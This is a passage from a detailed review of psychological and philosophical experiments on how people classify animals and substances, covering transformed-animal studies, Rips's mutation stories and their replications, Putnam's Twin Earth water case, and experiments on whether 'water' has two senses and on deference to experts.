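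Then they told new participants about a bee. In one story, scientists operate on it so that it looks like a spider. In another, they replace its insides with a spider's but leave its appearance alone. In a third, a newly hatched bee lives in a cage full of spiders. Half the participants read that the animal ended up spinning webs to catch insects, and half that it pollinated flowers and made honey. Participants rated the animal from 1 (definitely a bee) to 7 (definitely a spider). The table shows the average ratings. Each story had between 226 and 230 participants.

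| What happened to the bee | It spins webs | It makes honey |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists made it look like a spider | 5.73 | 2.57 |
| Scientists gave it a spider's insides | 5.00 | 1.97 |
| It grew up among spiders | 4.52 | 1.48 |

Most surprisingly, people were fairly sure that an animal with a spider's insides was a bee as long as it made honey (middle row).

Eleonore Neufeld's *Against Teleological Essentialism* argues that we should expect these results if people believe in DNA-like essences. People use an animal's behaviour as evidence about its hidden nature, just as they use smoke as evidence of fire. The stories never mention DNA, so if a bee starts to spin webs after an operation, readers may infer that the operation changed something deep inside it and call it a spider for that reason. Keil's readers could not draw this inference, because they knew that the surgeons had painted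 on the stripe.

This explanation works better for some of the stories than for others. In the first story, the scientists had put something for making webs into the bee and trained it to eat insects, so readers already knew why it behaved like a spider. In the second, Neufeld has to say that the essence is different from the insides, and that the bee's making honey shows that its essence survived. That may be so, but psychologists have long used people's answers about removing or swapping insides as evidence for essentialism, and those answers are weaker evidence if an animal can lose all its insides and keep its essence.

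Rose and Nichols also asked 320 people about offspring. This time the altered bee was a queen, and the scientists had a bee or a spider fertilise her eggs. People rated what would hatch, with higher numbers meaning spiders. When the father was a bee, the ratings averaged 3.41 if the mother spun webs and 2.10 if she made honey. When the father was a spider, they averaged 4.51 and 3.51. Rose and Nichols argue that people expect a purpose to pass to the young, since unhatched eggs don't behave in any way. Neufeld replies that the mother's behaviour is evidence about her DNA, which the young inherit. The ratings also suggest that calling the mother a spider was not always a considered biological judgment. Web-spinning mothers averaged 5.34, well on the spider side, but people leaned towards expecting bees from them when the father was a bee. Some of Asplin's participants also classified an altered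 animal differently from its young.

Neufeld writes that researchers would have to change an animal's looks, DNA and purpose one at a time to settle the dispute, while telling participants that the other two stayed the same. Joo and Yousif (2022), in *Are we Teleologically Essentialist?*, took a step in this direction by comparing changes of purpose with internal changes. They confirmed that a change of purpose affects what people call an animal, but found that internal changes matter at least as much. This counts against the view that purpose alone is the essence, but leaves open whether purpose matters in its own right or only as a clue.

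In newer experiments, Rose and Nichols, in *Explanation by essence*, asked people to explain a kind's features in their own words. People who think that an essence causes those features should mention that cause. Participants named the features that make a bee a bee, for instance, and then explained why it has them. For bees, raccoons, skunks and vultures, 79 percent of answers mentioned only a purpose and 1 percent only an underlying cause such as genes. Unfamiliarity with genes does not explain this result. When the question was why siblings of the same species differ, such as why some heron chicks have larger beaks than others in their brood, 62 percent of answers mentioned only a cause. When it was why two species differ, such as why herons have larger beaks than robins, 79 percent mentioned only a purpose.

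These answers show how people like to explain animals' features, but they are weaker evidence about what people think makes an animal the kind it is. The researchers counted "The wings help it to fly and its teeth help it to eat" as a purpose, but that answer describes the purpose of a bat's wings and teeth, not of bats themselves. Someone can consistently think that DNA makes a heron a heron and that a heron has a long beak for catching fish.

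The answers about non-living things are a problem for a general theory of purposes. Rose and Nichols's *Teleological Essentialism: Generalized* (2020) extended their view to artifacts and non-living natural kinds. But when Rose and Nichols later asked people to explain the features of non-living things such as lead, oxygen, rivers and valleys, only 5 percent of answers mentioned just a purpose, while 25 percent mentioned just a cause. For lead, 48 percent mentioned just a cause. Most of the other answers for non-living things mentioned neither, so many people may have no essence of either sort in mind when they think about a valley.

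## How many people keep an animal in its kind after a mutation?

When Hampton and colleagues gave students stories about an animal that had come to look and behave like something else, the number who kept it in its original kind ranged from 20 out of 32 to 1 out of 47, depending on the question and what the stories mentioned. Psychologists often cite a 1989 study by Lance Rips, which used similar stories, as evidence that people keep such an animal in its original kind.

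In one of Rips's stories, toxic waste turns a bird-like creature into something that looks and acts like an insect. It then mates with one of its original kind, and their young are bird-like. Participants rated whether the changed creature was more similar to a bird or an insect, which it was more typical of, and which it was more likely to be. In the other story, bird-like creatures called sorps naturally grow up into insect-like creatures called doons, and when two doons mate, their young are sorps. This time participants rated the sorp.

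Hampton and colleagues estimated Rips's averages from his graphs, on a scale from 1 (the kind the animal resembles at first) to 10 (the kind it resembles later). The mutated animals averaged 7.1 for typicality but 4.5 for membership. The midpoint is 5.5, so people judged a bird that came to resemble an insect, for example, to be more typical of insects but more likely to be a bird. The pattern was reversed for animals that had yet to mature, which averaged 3.2 for typicality and 5.8 for membership.

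Both ratings should have been on the same side of the midpoint if people put a thing in whichever category it most resembles, as many psychologists had thought. Rips proposed that people classify an animal by its deeper nature. Toxic waste changes a bird's looks but not its nature, while a sorp already has the nature of the doon it will become, much as a tadpole is a young frog. People tend to name animals after the adult form even when that stage is very brief. The female of one mayfly species spends a year or more as a nymph in the water and less than five minutes as a flying adult, but we still call it a mayfly.

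The mutation story is also a good test of essentialism against causal homeostasis. Keil's surgeons changed only the outside of the raccoon, but toxic waste changes an animal from within. Someone who classifies animals by a network of causes could reasonably decide that this one now works like an insect. Its young, however, suggest that whatever it inherited from its parents is intact, so someone who thinks an inherited essence determines its kind should still call it a bird.

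### Twelve students against twenty

Both of Rips's membership averages were close to the midpoint, so they could have come from people who disagreed. To find out, Hampton and colleagues wrote 16 new stories. In one, a small feathered animal looks and acts just like a hummingbird. It gradually develops transparent wings and a striped body, until it looks and acts just like a bee. Its young are like hummingbirds. Some students read that toxic contamination had caused the change, and others read an otherwise identical story in which the change was natural development.

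In the first experiment, 32 Princeton undergraduates rated typicality and membership for all 16 animals, half before the change and half after it. Mutated animals averaged 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for membership, close to Rips's averages. The membership average combined two groups with opposing views. Twelve students consistently said that mutated animals had changed kind, and the other 20 said that they hadn't.

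The 12 also said that animals changed kind when they matured naturally. The 20 disagreed with one another about maturation:

- Five gave the answers Rips had predicted. They thought that the young animal already belonged to the adult's kind.
- Nine thought that the adult still belonged to the kind it had resembled when young, which was also what its own offspring looked like.
- Three thought that maturing did change an animal's kind, perhaps because they were thinking of caterpillars and butterflies.
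- Three followed no consistent rule about maturation.

These differences reflected more than chance. Twenty-six of the 32 students followed one of four patterns in at least three out of four stories of every type. No more than 12 would have done so if they had judged each story independently.

Since so few students put the young animal in the adult's kind, its average membership rating was only 3.0, below the midpoint, whereas Rips's average of 5.8 was above it. One possible reason for the difference is that Hampton and colleagues dropped names like "sorp" and "doon". Rips had used two names in his maturation stories but only one in his mutation stories, which made the two sets hard to compare. But Hampton and colleagues also changed other things, such as telling readers which familiar animal the creature resembled, so their results don't show whether the names mattered.

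### What happened when the questions changed

Students in the first experiment may have exaggerated the gap between membership and typicality ratings because they answered both questions about each animal. In the second experiment, 48 other Princeton students read the same stories, but each answered only one type of question. The gap disappeared, with membership ratings following appearance and behaviour as closely as typicality ratings did. Of the 32 students who judged membership, 19 went by appearance and behaviour throughout, and only 8 showed any of the patterns in which a mutation leaves an animal's kind unchanged.

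Half of those 32 students said which animal the creature was "more likely to be", as in the first experiment, and the other half said which it was "more of". Hampton and colleagues had thought that the first wording might encourage essentialist answers. Five of 16 students showed an essentialist pattern with "more likely to be" and three of 16 with "more of", a difference too small to support that idea. The fairest comparison with the first experiment uses only the "more likely to be" group, since they answered the same question. The share of students showing an essentialist pattern fell from about half (17 of 32) in the first experiment to about a third (five of 16) in this group, but with only 16 people in the group, the fall could easily be chance.

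In their third experiment, Hampton and colleagues asked 46 students at the University of Georgia to classify each animal both before and after its change, choosing between the two kinds. After the change, the students chose the new kind 84 percent of the time, and 37 of the 46 consistently went by appearance and behaviour. The answers were almost the same whether the cause was contamination or natural development. Hampton and colleagues had expected more essentialist answers in this experiment, because they thought people would be reluctant to say outright that an animal had changed from one kind into another.

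Hampton and colleagues could not explain this, but they point out that the students came from a different university and answered on a computer instead of on paper. The result also makes it harder to explain the first experiment by the pairing of questions, because the Georgia students rated similarity and typicality just before they chose a category, yet few gave essentialist answers. Perhaps the contrast between the animal before and after its change mattered more to them. Someone who has just said that the animal was a hummingbird before the change may feel that the next question, about the animal afterward, needs a different answer.

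Another 47 Georgia students read the same stories without the sentence about offspring, and all but one went by appearance and behaviour. This suggests that most of the essentialists in the other groups were probably treating the young as evidence that the parent's genes had survived. If they had believed that nothing that happens to an animal can change its kind, they would have kept it in its kind without being told about its young. The comparison is not conclusive, because only six of the 46 students who read about offspring were essentialists, and Hampton and colleagues tested the two groups one after the other instead of assigning people at random.

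The table shows how many people followed each pattern.

| What people judged | People | Went by appearance | Rips's pattern | Always the kind of its offspring | Only maturing changes the kind | No consistent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality and "more likely to be" | 32 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| "More likely to be" only | 16 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "More of" only | 16 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
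| Kind before and after the change | 46 | 37 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, with no mention of offspring | 47 | 46 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only seven of the 110 people in the first four rows gave the answers that Rips had described. Those answers require believing both that a mutated animal keeps its kind and that a young animal belongs to the kind it will resemble as an adult. Sixty-eight people consistently rejected the first belief. Most of those who accepted it rejected the second, and 19 put the animal in the same kind as its offspring in both types of story. But those 19 were no less essentialist than the seven, because someone who believes that an animal has the same essence all its life can name its kind after either the young form or the adult one. So the 68 people who went by appearance are stronger evidence against essentialism than the rarity of Rips's exact pattern.

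### Did they think the insides had changed?

Hampton and colleagues argue that most of the 68 relied on more than appearance. They think people who read that an animal now behaves like a bee infer that its insides now work like a bee's, and classify it by this new network of causes. If so, causal homeostasis would be about twice as common as essentialism among these students.

Some of the students' written reasons support this. One student wrote that being able to make a web is the key to being a spider. Another wrote that a giraffe's behaviour depends on its long neck, so an animal that had lost the neck was more likely to be a camel. Of the 12 students in the first experiment who judged by appearance, ten mentioned something besides appearance and behaviour in at least some of their answers.

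However, that count is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hampton and colleagues classed a reason as "deep" if it mentioned the offspring, and the offspring were evidence against these students' answers. One student, for example, thought the animal was more likely to be an octopus because of its description, but was less confident because its young were like jellyfish. This student had considered more than looks, but had not said that the animal's insides were now those of an octopus. In the second experiment, nine of the 19 students who went by appearance mentioned only appearance and behaviour.

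The students may instead have been choosing the most useful name. If an animal looks and behaves just like a horse, "horse" is a good word for pointing it out to someone, whatever its history. People often name things this way. They call Jerusalem oak and poison oak oaks, though neither is in the oak genus. Hampton and colleagues admit that this explanation fits their students' choices equally well, but they doubt it because they think people would take "Is it more likely to be a squirrel or a rabbit?" as a question about what the animal really is.

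They also have some evidence from the third experiment, in which students rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When the story mentioned offspring, average confidence fell from 4.4 before the change to 4.0 after it. When it didn't, average confidence barely changed, from 4.3 to 4.4. If everyone had just been choosing a convenient name, the offspring should not have mattered. But a student who wasn't sure whether the question was about names or biology would also have been less confident when the two suggested different answers.

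Asplin's surgery experiment somewhat supports the naming explanation, because adults in it usually called an animal by the name of what it now looked like, even though they knew that surgeons had only disguised it. A mutation story could test this explanation more directly by telling readers that the animal's insides had stayed the same. People who classify by causes should then go back to the original kind, while people who are choosing a handy name should not. Hampton and colleagues also suggest testing the explanation by explicitly asking people to distinguish a thing's name from its underlying nature.

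### "Biologically speaking"

Wording can affect typicality judgments too. When Charles Kalish asked people in a 1995 study how typical a transformed animal was "biologically speaking", the gap between typicality and membership shrank or disappeared. Kalish didn't report this comparison, but Hampton and colleagues found it in data he sent them. Robert Goldstone got a similar result with Rips's stories when he told people to consider all the available information in judging which species an animal was more like.

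People who see the word "typical" on its own probably think mainly of how an animal looks and acts, so the gap between Rips's two ratings may show only that his questions led people to consider different facts. This makes the gap weaker evidence that people believe in essences, but it doesn't show that they don't. An essentialist asked to judge an animal "biologically speaking" would also think about its essence, and her two ratings would agree.

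In *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, Kalish (1992) studied whether an animal can belong to a kind to some degree by having 19 University of Michigan students rate ordinary and altered animals. One altered animal was a fish that hatched near a nuclear power plant's waste pipe and grew up to slither on land with a forked tongue. The students could rate an animal as completely a member of a kind, not a member at all, or at one of seven steps in between. About 80 percent of their answers about who counts as female were at one of the two extremes. They chose the steps in between more often for surgically altered animals, and much more often for mutated ones like the fish.

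This adds to the finding in *Domain differences in absolute judgments of category membership* that adults mostly treat membership as all-or-none for ordinary animals. People may think that every animal they have met either is or isn't a fish, yet have no firm opinion about this mutated animal.

In a second study, Kalish told 20 students about two people, John and Jane, who disagree about what to call a strange animal. The students said whether one of them had to be wrong or whether people could legitimately disagree. They allowed disagreement more often about mutated animals than about matters of definition, such as whether a number is even. The difference was smaller for surgically altered animals. Kalish's instructions had explained that membership can be a matter of degree, which may have made the students more tolerant. But in pilot work, many students who accepted disagreements about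 animals explained that John and Jane might be using different criteria, one going by how a creature looks and the other by its biology. Kalish planned to use "biologically speaking" to tell people which criterion he meant.

### Slow and sudden changes

How quickly the animal changes may also affect people's answers. Pothos, Hahn and Prat-Sala (2009), in *Similarity chains in the transformational paradigm*, reasoned that people who classify by similarity should be more willing to keep a creature in its kind if they see it halfway through the change, because the halfway form links the first to the last. People who believe in essences might be less willing, because they know that species evolve slowly over many generations. To them, a gradual change should seem more likely to produce a new kind, while a sudden one might seem as superficial as a snake shedding its skin.

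In one experiment, 62 students at the University of Winchester imagined that they were journalists covering a space mission. They saw diagrams of aliens called Tristals, made of simple shapes such as a circle with a triangle on each side. In the story, exhaust fumes from the spaceship then changed every shape in the aliens. Only one group of students saw an intermediate stage of the change. Both groups then decided whether the changed creatures, now called Oxe-Tristals, were still Tristals.

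Students who had seen the intermediate stage were more likely to say yes, as the similarity account predicts, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). The new name contains the old one, which may have encouraged people in both groups to say yes. With creatures from Earth, Pothos and colleagues found the opposite, which fits essentialism better. They suggest that people think about essences mainly when a creature fits what they already know about the living world, and few people know anything about how aliens reproduce or evolve. The students were divided, as in the experiments by Hampton and colleagues, and many who judged the aliens went against the trend.

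## Do people call a liquid water because it is H2O?

A liquid makes a simpler test than a mutated animal. It has no young and no behaviour, so a story only has to contrast how it looks and tastes with what it consists of. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known such story in 1975. Philosophers mostly expected everyone to give the same answer to it, but many people have given a different one when researchers asked them.

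### Twin Earth

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes, rivers and taps contain a complicated compound, which he abbreviated to XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes the same as water and quenches thirst equally well, and people there call it "water". Putnam judged that it isn't water, and that a visitor from Earth who calls it "water" is mistaken.

McDowell explains Putnam's reasoning in *Externalism without Essentialism*. Putnam thought that people on Earth use "water" for whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff they have called "water" before. The word applies only to that liquid, even if scientists take centuries to find out what makes it the same liquid. So in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, "water" already referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. An English speaker then and her double could have been in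 exactly the same state of mind and still have meant different liquids. Putnam concluded that the meaning of a word depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and on other speakers, including specialists.

The argument for this conclusion about language starts from a judgment that Putnam expected his readers to share. Philosophers came to treat that judgment as obvious. *Water is and is not H2O* (Tobia, Newman and Knobe, 2020) quotes one of them, Korman, who wrote of people who don't share it that "it is hard to know what to do with such people". By 1980, according to McDowell, Putnam himself had come to think it "far too strong" to say that water is H2O in all possible worlds, because we would also use the word "water" for a similar liquid whose molecules each had 20 hydrogen atoms and 10 oxygen atoms.

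Psychologists treat the story as a discovery case that bears on essentialism. If people think a hidden property makes a liquid water, and they learned at school that this property is being H2O, they should agree with Putnam.

### How much H2O is there in tea?

In 1994, the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people to estimate how much H2O various liquids contain. On average, they estimated 91 percent for tea and 83 percent for salt water. If people called a liquid water whenever it contained enough H2O, any amount that was enough for salt water would also be enough for tea. Malt argued that something else must matter too, such as where a liquid comes from and what people use it for.

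Barbara Abbott replied that tea is water, but speakers avoid calling it that because "tea" is more informative. A host who offers you water and hands you a cup of tea has misled you, even if the tea is almost all H2O. Abbott also pointed out that "water" is vague enough to allow for impurities. People give a liquid its own name when its other ingredients are essential to it, as the extract from the leaves is to tea. Salt is not essential to water, so salt water is still called water.

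In Abbott's reply, human interests play a large part in which liquids people call "water", which is much of what Malt wanted to show. But the reply also shows that the percentages can't answer Putnam's question, which was whether people would call a liquid "water" if it contained no H2O at all. Tea and salt water both contain plenty of H2O, so they can only show that containing H2O isn't enough for people to call a liquid "water".

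In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) repeated Malt's experiments in Italy with chemists as well as laypeople. The table gives the average estimates for 47 liquids that Italians call water, such as river water and mineral water, and 47 that they don't, such as tea and tears.

| Who made the estimate | H2O in liquids that people call water | H2O in other liquids |
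|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 69% | 51% |
| Chemists | 96% | 68% |

Both chemists and laypeople thought that the waters contained more H2O than the other liquids, but the two sets overlapped. Even the chemists rated some of the other liquids as high as 96 percent H2O and some of the waters as low as 85 percent. The laypeople's estimates were far too low for most waters, but this matters little for the argument because the theory concerns what people believe the liquid contains.

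Mazzuca and colleagues also asked other people to rate how typical each water was and how central it was to human life. Laypeople's two ratings were closely correlated (0.87), but their typicality ratings were almost unrelated to the first group's estimates of H2O content. For chemists, those estimates helped predict typicality only slightly. These ratings are weaker evidence about what counts as water, since people may find tap water more typical than distilled water and still think that both are water because they are H2O.

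### Adding a third answer

Experiments modelled on Twin Earth completely separate appearance from composition. Braisby, Franks and Hampton ran some in 1996, using "cat" and other common words. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) reports that 58 percent of the answers in one experiment and 76 percent in another fitted Putnam's theory.

Some people also seemed to contradict themselves about Tibby, who turns out to be a robot that is operated from Mars. They gave the same verdict on two sentences, one saying that she is a cat but that people had mistakenly thought she was a mammal, and the other saying that she is a Martian-controlled robot and not a cat. Braisby and colleagues inferred that people were switching between two meanings of "cat". But each sentence awkwardly combines a claim about whether Tibby is a cat with a fact about what she turned out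 to be, and a person who recognised the fact might have answered "true" without thinking much about the rest.

Tobia and colleagues let people say both things at once. To avoid slanting the wording towards their own hypothesis, they used stories that another researcher, Corcoran, had written for a different purpose. In the water story, astronauts land on a planet that looks just like Earth and drink from its lakes. A chemical analysis then shows that the liquid consists entirely of elemental atoms, rather than a compound like H2O. When Corcoran asked people whether they agreed that "the liquid is water", the average was near the middle of the scale, but the answers clustered towards the two ends.

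Tobia and colleagues recruited 600 people online. Some read about the liquid and chose one of three statements: that it is water, that it is not water, or that it is water in one sense but "ultimately", given what it really means to be water, is "not truly water at all" in another. Others read about a metal that resembles gold or an animal that resembles a tiger, and chose from matching statements. For comparison, some people read about things that differed from water, gold or tigers in both appearance and hidden structure. The researchers analysed only the responses of the 391 people who correctly answered two questions about the story.

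| What people read about | In one sense yes, in another no | It is | It is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid that seems like water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Metal that seems like gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Animal that seems like a tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Liquid that doesn't seem like water | 15% | 4% | 81% |
| Metal that doesn't seem like gold | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Animal that doesn't seem like a tiger | 25% | 0% | 75% |

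Only a quarter of those who read about the water-like liquid gave the answer that philosophers expected. The lower half of the table shows that people rarely chose the long statement just because it sounded thoughtful. But between 15 and 25 percent chose it for things that were like water, gold or tigers in neither respect, so some people who chose it in the upper half were probably hedging too.

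Leaving out a third of the participants could have distorted the result. When Tobia and colleagues included everyone, appearance still clearly affected the answers, but the effect was smaller. The odds of choosing "it is not" when the thing looked different were about seven times higher among the 391 and about three times higher among all participants. One would expect the effect to shrink in this way if many of those who failed the questions had not read carefully.

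One sentence in the stories may have encouraged the double answer. In it, scientists report that the liquid doesn't belong to the same scientific category as water, but that this is "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification". This separates the scientific point of view from every other, so it could give readers the idea that "water" has two senses even if they had never thought of it that way.

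In a second experiment, 182 new people rated the two halves of the long statement separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For things that looked like water, gold or tigers, the average was 4.73 for the half saying there's a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind, and 4.39 for the half saying there's a sense in which it truly doesn't. A substantial number of people rated both halves above the midpoint of 4, so these averages did not come only from disagreement between people. When the thing looked different as well, the averages were 2.92 and 5.48.

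### Two senses, a borderline case or loose talk

Tobia and colleagues compare four theories of how people decide whether something belongs to a natural kind:

- If people consider only surface features, they should say that the liquid is water.
- If they consider only deeper causes such as chemical structure, they should say that it isn't.
- If they combine both in a single judgment, they might say that it is water, that it isn't or that it is "sort of water", depending on how much weight each has.
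- If they use each separately, they should say that it is water in one sense and not in another.

The results fit the last theory best if we take the long statement at face value. They are strong evidence against the first, since 79 percent of people who read about the water-like liquid chose a statement that it is not water in at least one sense. The other two theories are harder to rule out.

Someone who combines the two kinds of feature might regard the liquid as a borderline case and choose the long statement because "sort of" wasn't an option. Tobia and colleagues compare her to someone asked whether a man of five feet eleven is tall. Height is her only standard, but she might still say that in a sense he is and in a sense he isn't. They suggest testing whether people talk this way about height, but they didn't run the test.

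In an earlier draft, Tobia and colleagues explain how the two theories differ. A borderline chair has some features of a chair and lacks others, so it partly meets a single standard. If people have two standards for water, the Twin Earth liquid can completely meet one and completely fail the other. People should then strongly agree both that it is water in a sense and that it isn't. The ratings in the second experiment, 4.73 and 4.39 out of 7, are not strong agreement, and Tobia and colleagues accept that this makes the experiment weaker evidence against a single combined standard.

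A defender of Putnam could say instead that people who chose the long statement were using "water" loosely in its first half. A child may call a plastic duck a duck, and her parents may agree that "in a sense" it is one, though none of them thinks it is a real duck. The words "ultimately" and "truly" make this reading tempting, because they present the chemical sense as the real one.

Tobia and colleagues reply that people accept statements of the same form about a mother who has no feelings for her children, and plainly mean that she is literally a mother in one sense. This shows that such a sentence can express two literal senses, but not that it does so for water. A better objection to the loose-talk reading, on which only H2O is literally water, is that if people in practical situations go by how a liquid looks and what it does, then much of their everyday use of "water" doesn't follow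 the word's literal meaning.

### Chemistry classes, swimming pools and salmon

If people have two standards, the situation might determine which one they apply when they can give only one answer. Tobia and colleagues gave 456 people the stories about water, gold and tigers, and set some of the stories in a scientific or legal context. In the scientific version of the water story, a university requires its science department to give every student water for a practical test. In the legal version, a town forbids residents to make home pools of water without approval. People rated the statement that the liquid from Twin Earth is water.

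They agreed more in the legal setting than in the scientific one. Ratings given without a setting fell in between. These were reliably higher than ratings in the scientific setting, but not reliably lower than those in the legal one. The setting explained only about 4 percent of the variation in the ratings, so most of the disagreement must have had other causes.

Tobia and colleagues take the shift as further evidence for two standards, but they acknowledge that a single standard with adjustable weights could also produce it. For example, orange juice is high in both vitamins and sugar, so people may call it healthy in one conversation and unhealthy in another without having two concepts of health.

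The purpose of each rule may also have affected the answers. Someone could drown in a pool of the new liquid as easily as in a pool of H2O, so a reader who thinks the town's rule should cover it has a reason to agree that it is water. Some readers may have followed the rule's purpose over its wording, as with Knobe's late-night singer. Some of the shift may therefore reflect what people thought the town or the university should do rather than what they thought the liquid was.

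Twin Earth is far-fetched, so Tobia and colleagues wrote a more realistic story, in which a laboratory alters the genes of salmon to make them grow all year round. The fish look and taste like ordinary salmon. They are for laboratory tests in the scientific setting and for sale at a farmers' market in the legal setting. Because people who answer online surveys may not think hard, the researchers gave the story to 193 graduate students, nearly all of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale, as well as to 150 people online.

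Both groups agreed more that the fish were salmon in the legal setting than in the scientific one, and the two groups' ratings did not differ reliably. All the graduate students answered the question about the story correctly, so carelessness doesn't explain the shift. But these were mainly well-educated people, not experts on fish. Economists and political scientists were the most numerous, and neuroscience was the only biological department involved. Machery, Olivola and colleagues (2023), in *Is Identity Essentialism a Fundamental Feature of Human Cognition?*, found that people with more education gave more essentialist answers to a different story, about a liquid that resembles water.

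The salmon story is also a less clear case than Twin Earth. According to the story, the fish doesn't contain the genes of salmon, but scientists made it by modifying salmon genes to speed up growth. A reader could reasonably think that a salmon with a few altered genes still has nearly everything that makes it a salmon. So someone who classifies fish only by their genes might hesitate, and the setting could influence her answer even though she uses a single standard.

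### Does "water" have two meanings?

Even if people have two ways of deciding what is water, the word may not have two meanings. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, think that natural kind terms like "water" do have two. Such a word can refer either to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it, or to the kind of thing people were dealing with when they introduced the word, even if they described it badly. Which meaning applies depends on the conversation. Tobia and colleagues suggest that "water" could be like "book", which can mean either a printed copy or the work that all the copies contain.

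Devitt and Porter object that a word is ambiguous only if speakers regularly use it in each sense. "Book" meets this condition, because people often use it to mean a particular copy and often to mean the work. But when someone says that there is water in the Hoover Dam, the sentence is true in either sense of "water", and nothing suggests that she meant one rather than the other.

This is a good objection to the claim that English has two established meanings for "water", but a weaker one to the claim that people have two standards. Nearly everything on Earth that looks and behaves like water is H2O, so the two standards would seldom give different results, and people could have both without noticing.

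The wording of an ambiguous answer seems to have affected how many people chose it. In 2009, Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja offered participants the option "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", and only 17 percent chose it. Tobia and colleagues' statement was much more popular, perhaps because it explains how yes and no can both be right. It may have helped people express a view they already had, or it may have given them a new one.

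Devitt and Porter also distrust experiments that ask people what a word refers to, because people can use a word without being reliable judges of what it refers to. They think asking whether a sentence is true is better, but that still supplies the wording, so they preferred to let people produce their own sentences. They expected this method to support a theory like Putnam's, but it didn't.

Their story, adapted from one by Nichols and colleagues, is about medieval researchers who described a bull-like animal with a heavy head, scales and poisonous breath, and called it "catoblepas". Historians have discovered that the researchers had seen wildebeest and misdescribed them. Devitt and Porter asked 80 people what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. Catoblepas never existed if the description determines what the word refers to, but they are wildebeest if the animals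 the researchers saw determine it. Thirty replies implied that catoblepas are wildebeest, and 23 implied that they never existed. Devitt and Porter discarded the other 27 as unclear.

When the questions were changed to true-or-false, people tended to accept whatever they read. In one group, 34 of 38 said it was true that catoblepas were real animals that people had falsely described. In another, 33 of 40 said it was true that catoblepas did not really exist. Another 62 people judged both statements, one after the other, and half contradicted themselves, nearly always by calling both true.

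People switching between two meanings might do this, but Devitt and Porter found no sign in participants' explanations that they were aware of any ambiguity. People who had noticed two readings should also have been less sure which one was intended, but the first two groups were very confident, with averages above 8 out of 10.

Devitt and Porter mostly blame the test, because nobody can reveal the established meaning of a word she has just met. That problem doesn't arise with "water" or "tiger", although they have doubts about fantastical stories in general. They suspect that no single theory covers all natural kind terms. Biologists may use "echidna" for whatever has the right ancestry or genes, while "predator" just describes how an animal gets its food. They think that for most people "water" has one meaning, which involves both the liquid's practical properties and its hidden structure.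 When a liquid has only one of these, as on Twin Earth, there may be no fact about whether the word applies.

The results of the three experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), by Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, also fit a single mixed meaning of this sort. People considered both appearance and underlying nature, and the more similar a new sample was to familiar ones, the more they regarded it as belonging to the kind. This supports the third of the four theories better than the fourth.

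But Haukioja, Toorman and colleagues tested the ambiguity view directly in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023). They told 600 people about newly discovered samples that seemed identical to a familiar kind but had a different deep structure, including a water-like liquid that wasn't H2O. They used three sets of questions to find out whether people thought the samples belonged to the kind. The answers did not fit the ambiguity view's predictions but were consistent with the view that only the underlying essence matters.

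This study was as large as Tobia and colleagues' first experiment and used the same type of story, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the questions than with the liquid. The difference also makes it unsafe to conclude that ordinary people reject Putnam's verdict. There is firmer evidence that people's willingness to call the liquid water depends on which answers they can give.

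Chemists may be the people most likely to have two meanings of "water". Devitt and Porter suggest that chemists use the word for H2O in the laboratory and for the familiar liquid when they talk to everyone else. Mazzuca and colleagues' Italian experiments offer some support. Chemists accepted sentences like "X is a type of water" about things like mineral water as readily as laypeople did, but they were more likely to also accept that such liquids are "only partly water". Accepting both makes sense if "water" means the whole liquid, minerals included, in the first sentence and only the H2O in the second. But chemists also know more about what is dissolved in mineral water, and laypeople who learned the same facts might accept both sentences too.

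## Do people think experts can settle what something is?

Most people who own a gold ring couldn't test whether it is brass. Putnam thought they can still mean gold by "gold", because other people in their community know how to run the test. He called this the division of linguistic labour. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he thought his word "elm" still referred only to elms, because he relied on people who could.

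If Putnam is right, someone whose own concept doesn't settle an odd case may still have an answer, the one specialists would give. But relying on specialists can mean several things. A person may let them correct her beliefs about facts. If she learns from a zoologist that snakes aren't slimy, she changes a belief about snakes and keeps using the word "snake" as before. She may also let specialists decide where a word applies. The International Astronomical Union voted in 2006 to reclassify Pluto as a dwarf planet, and Hampton (2024) points out in *Varieties of Natural Concepts* that this changed both the definition of "planet" in astronomy and what the word refers to. Anyone who then stopped calling Pluto a planet let astronomers change what she applied the word to. Finally, she may believe that a word has a correct boundary to be discovered, whether or not specialists are the ones who discover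 it.

A person can hold one of these attitudes without the other. Someone may accept the line astronomers draw but think it arbitrary. Someone else may be sure that a strange creature either is or isn't a fish, and equally sure that biologists have classified it wrongly.

### Which categories have a right answer?

In 1990, Barbara Malt told people about things that seemed halfway between two categories, such as a tree between an oak and a maple, or a vessel between a boat and a ship. They could answer that they would ask an expert, that you could call it whichever you want, or that they could tell which it was with more time. Braisby reports in *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds* (2003) that 75 percent chose the expert for natural kinds, while 63 percent chose "call it whichever you want" for artifacts.

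So most people thought there was something to find out about the tree, but not about the vessel. Braisby notes that they might still have rejected the expert's opinion. They might also have wanted only facts from the botanist, such as the tree's parentage, and intended to choose the name themselves. Kalish's question about John and Jane was a more direct test, because he asked whether one of them had to be wrong when they disagreed about an animal. His students often said no when the animal was a mutant, so people don't always assume there is one right answer, even about animals.

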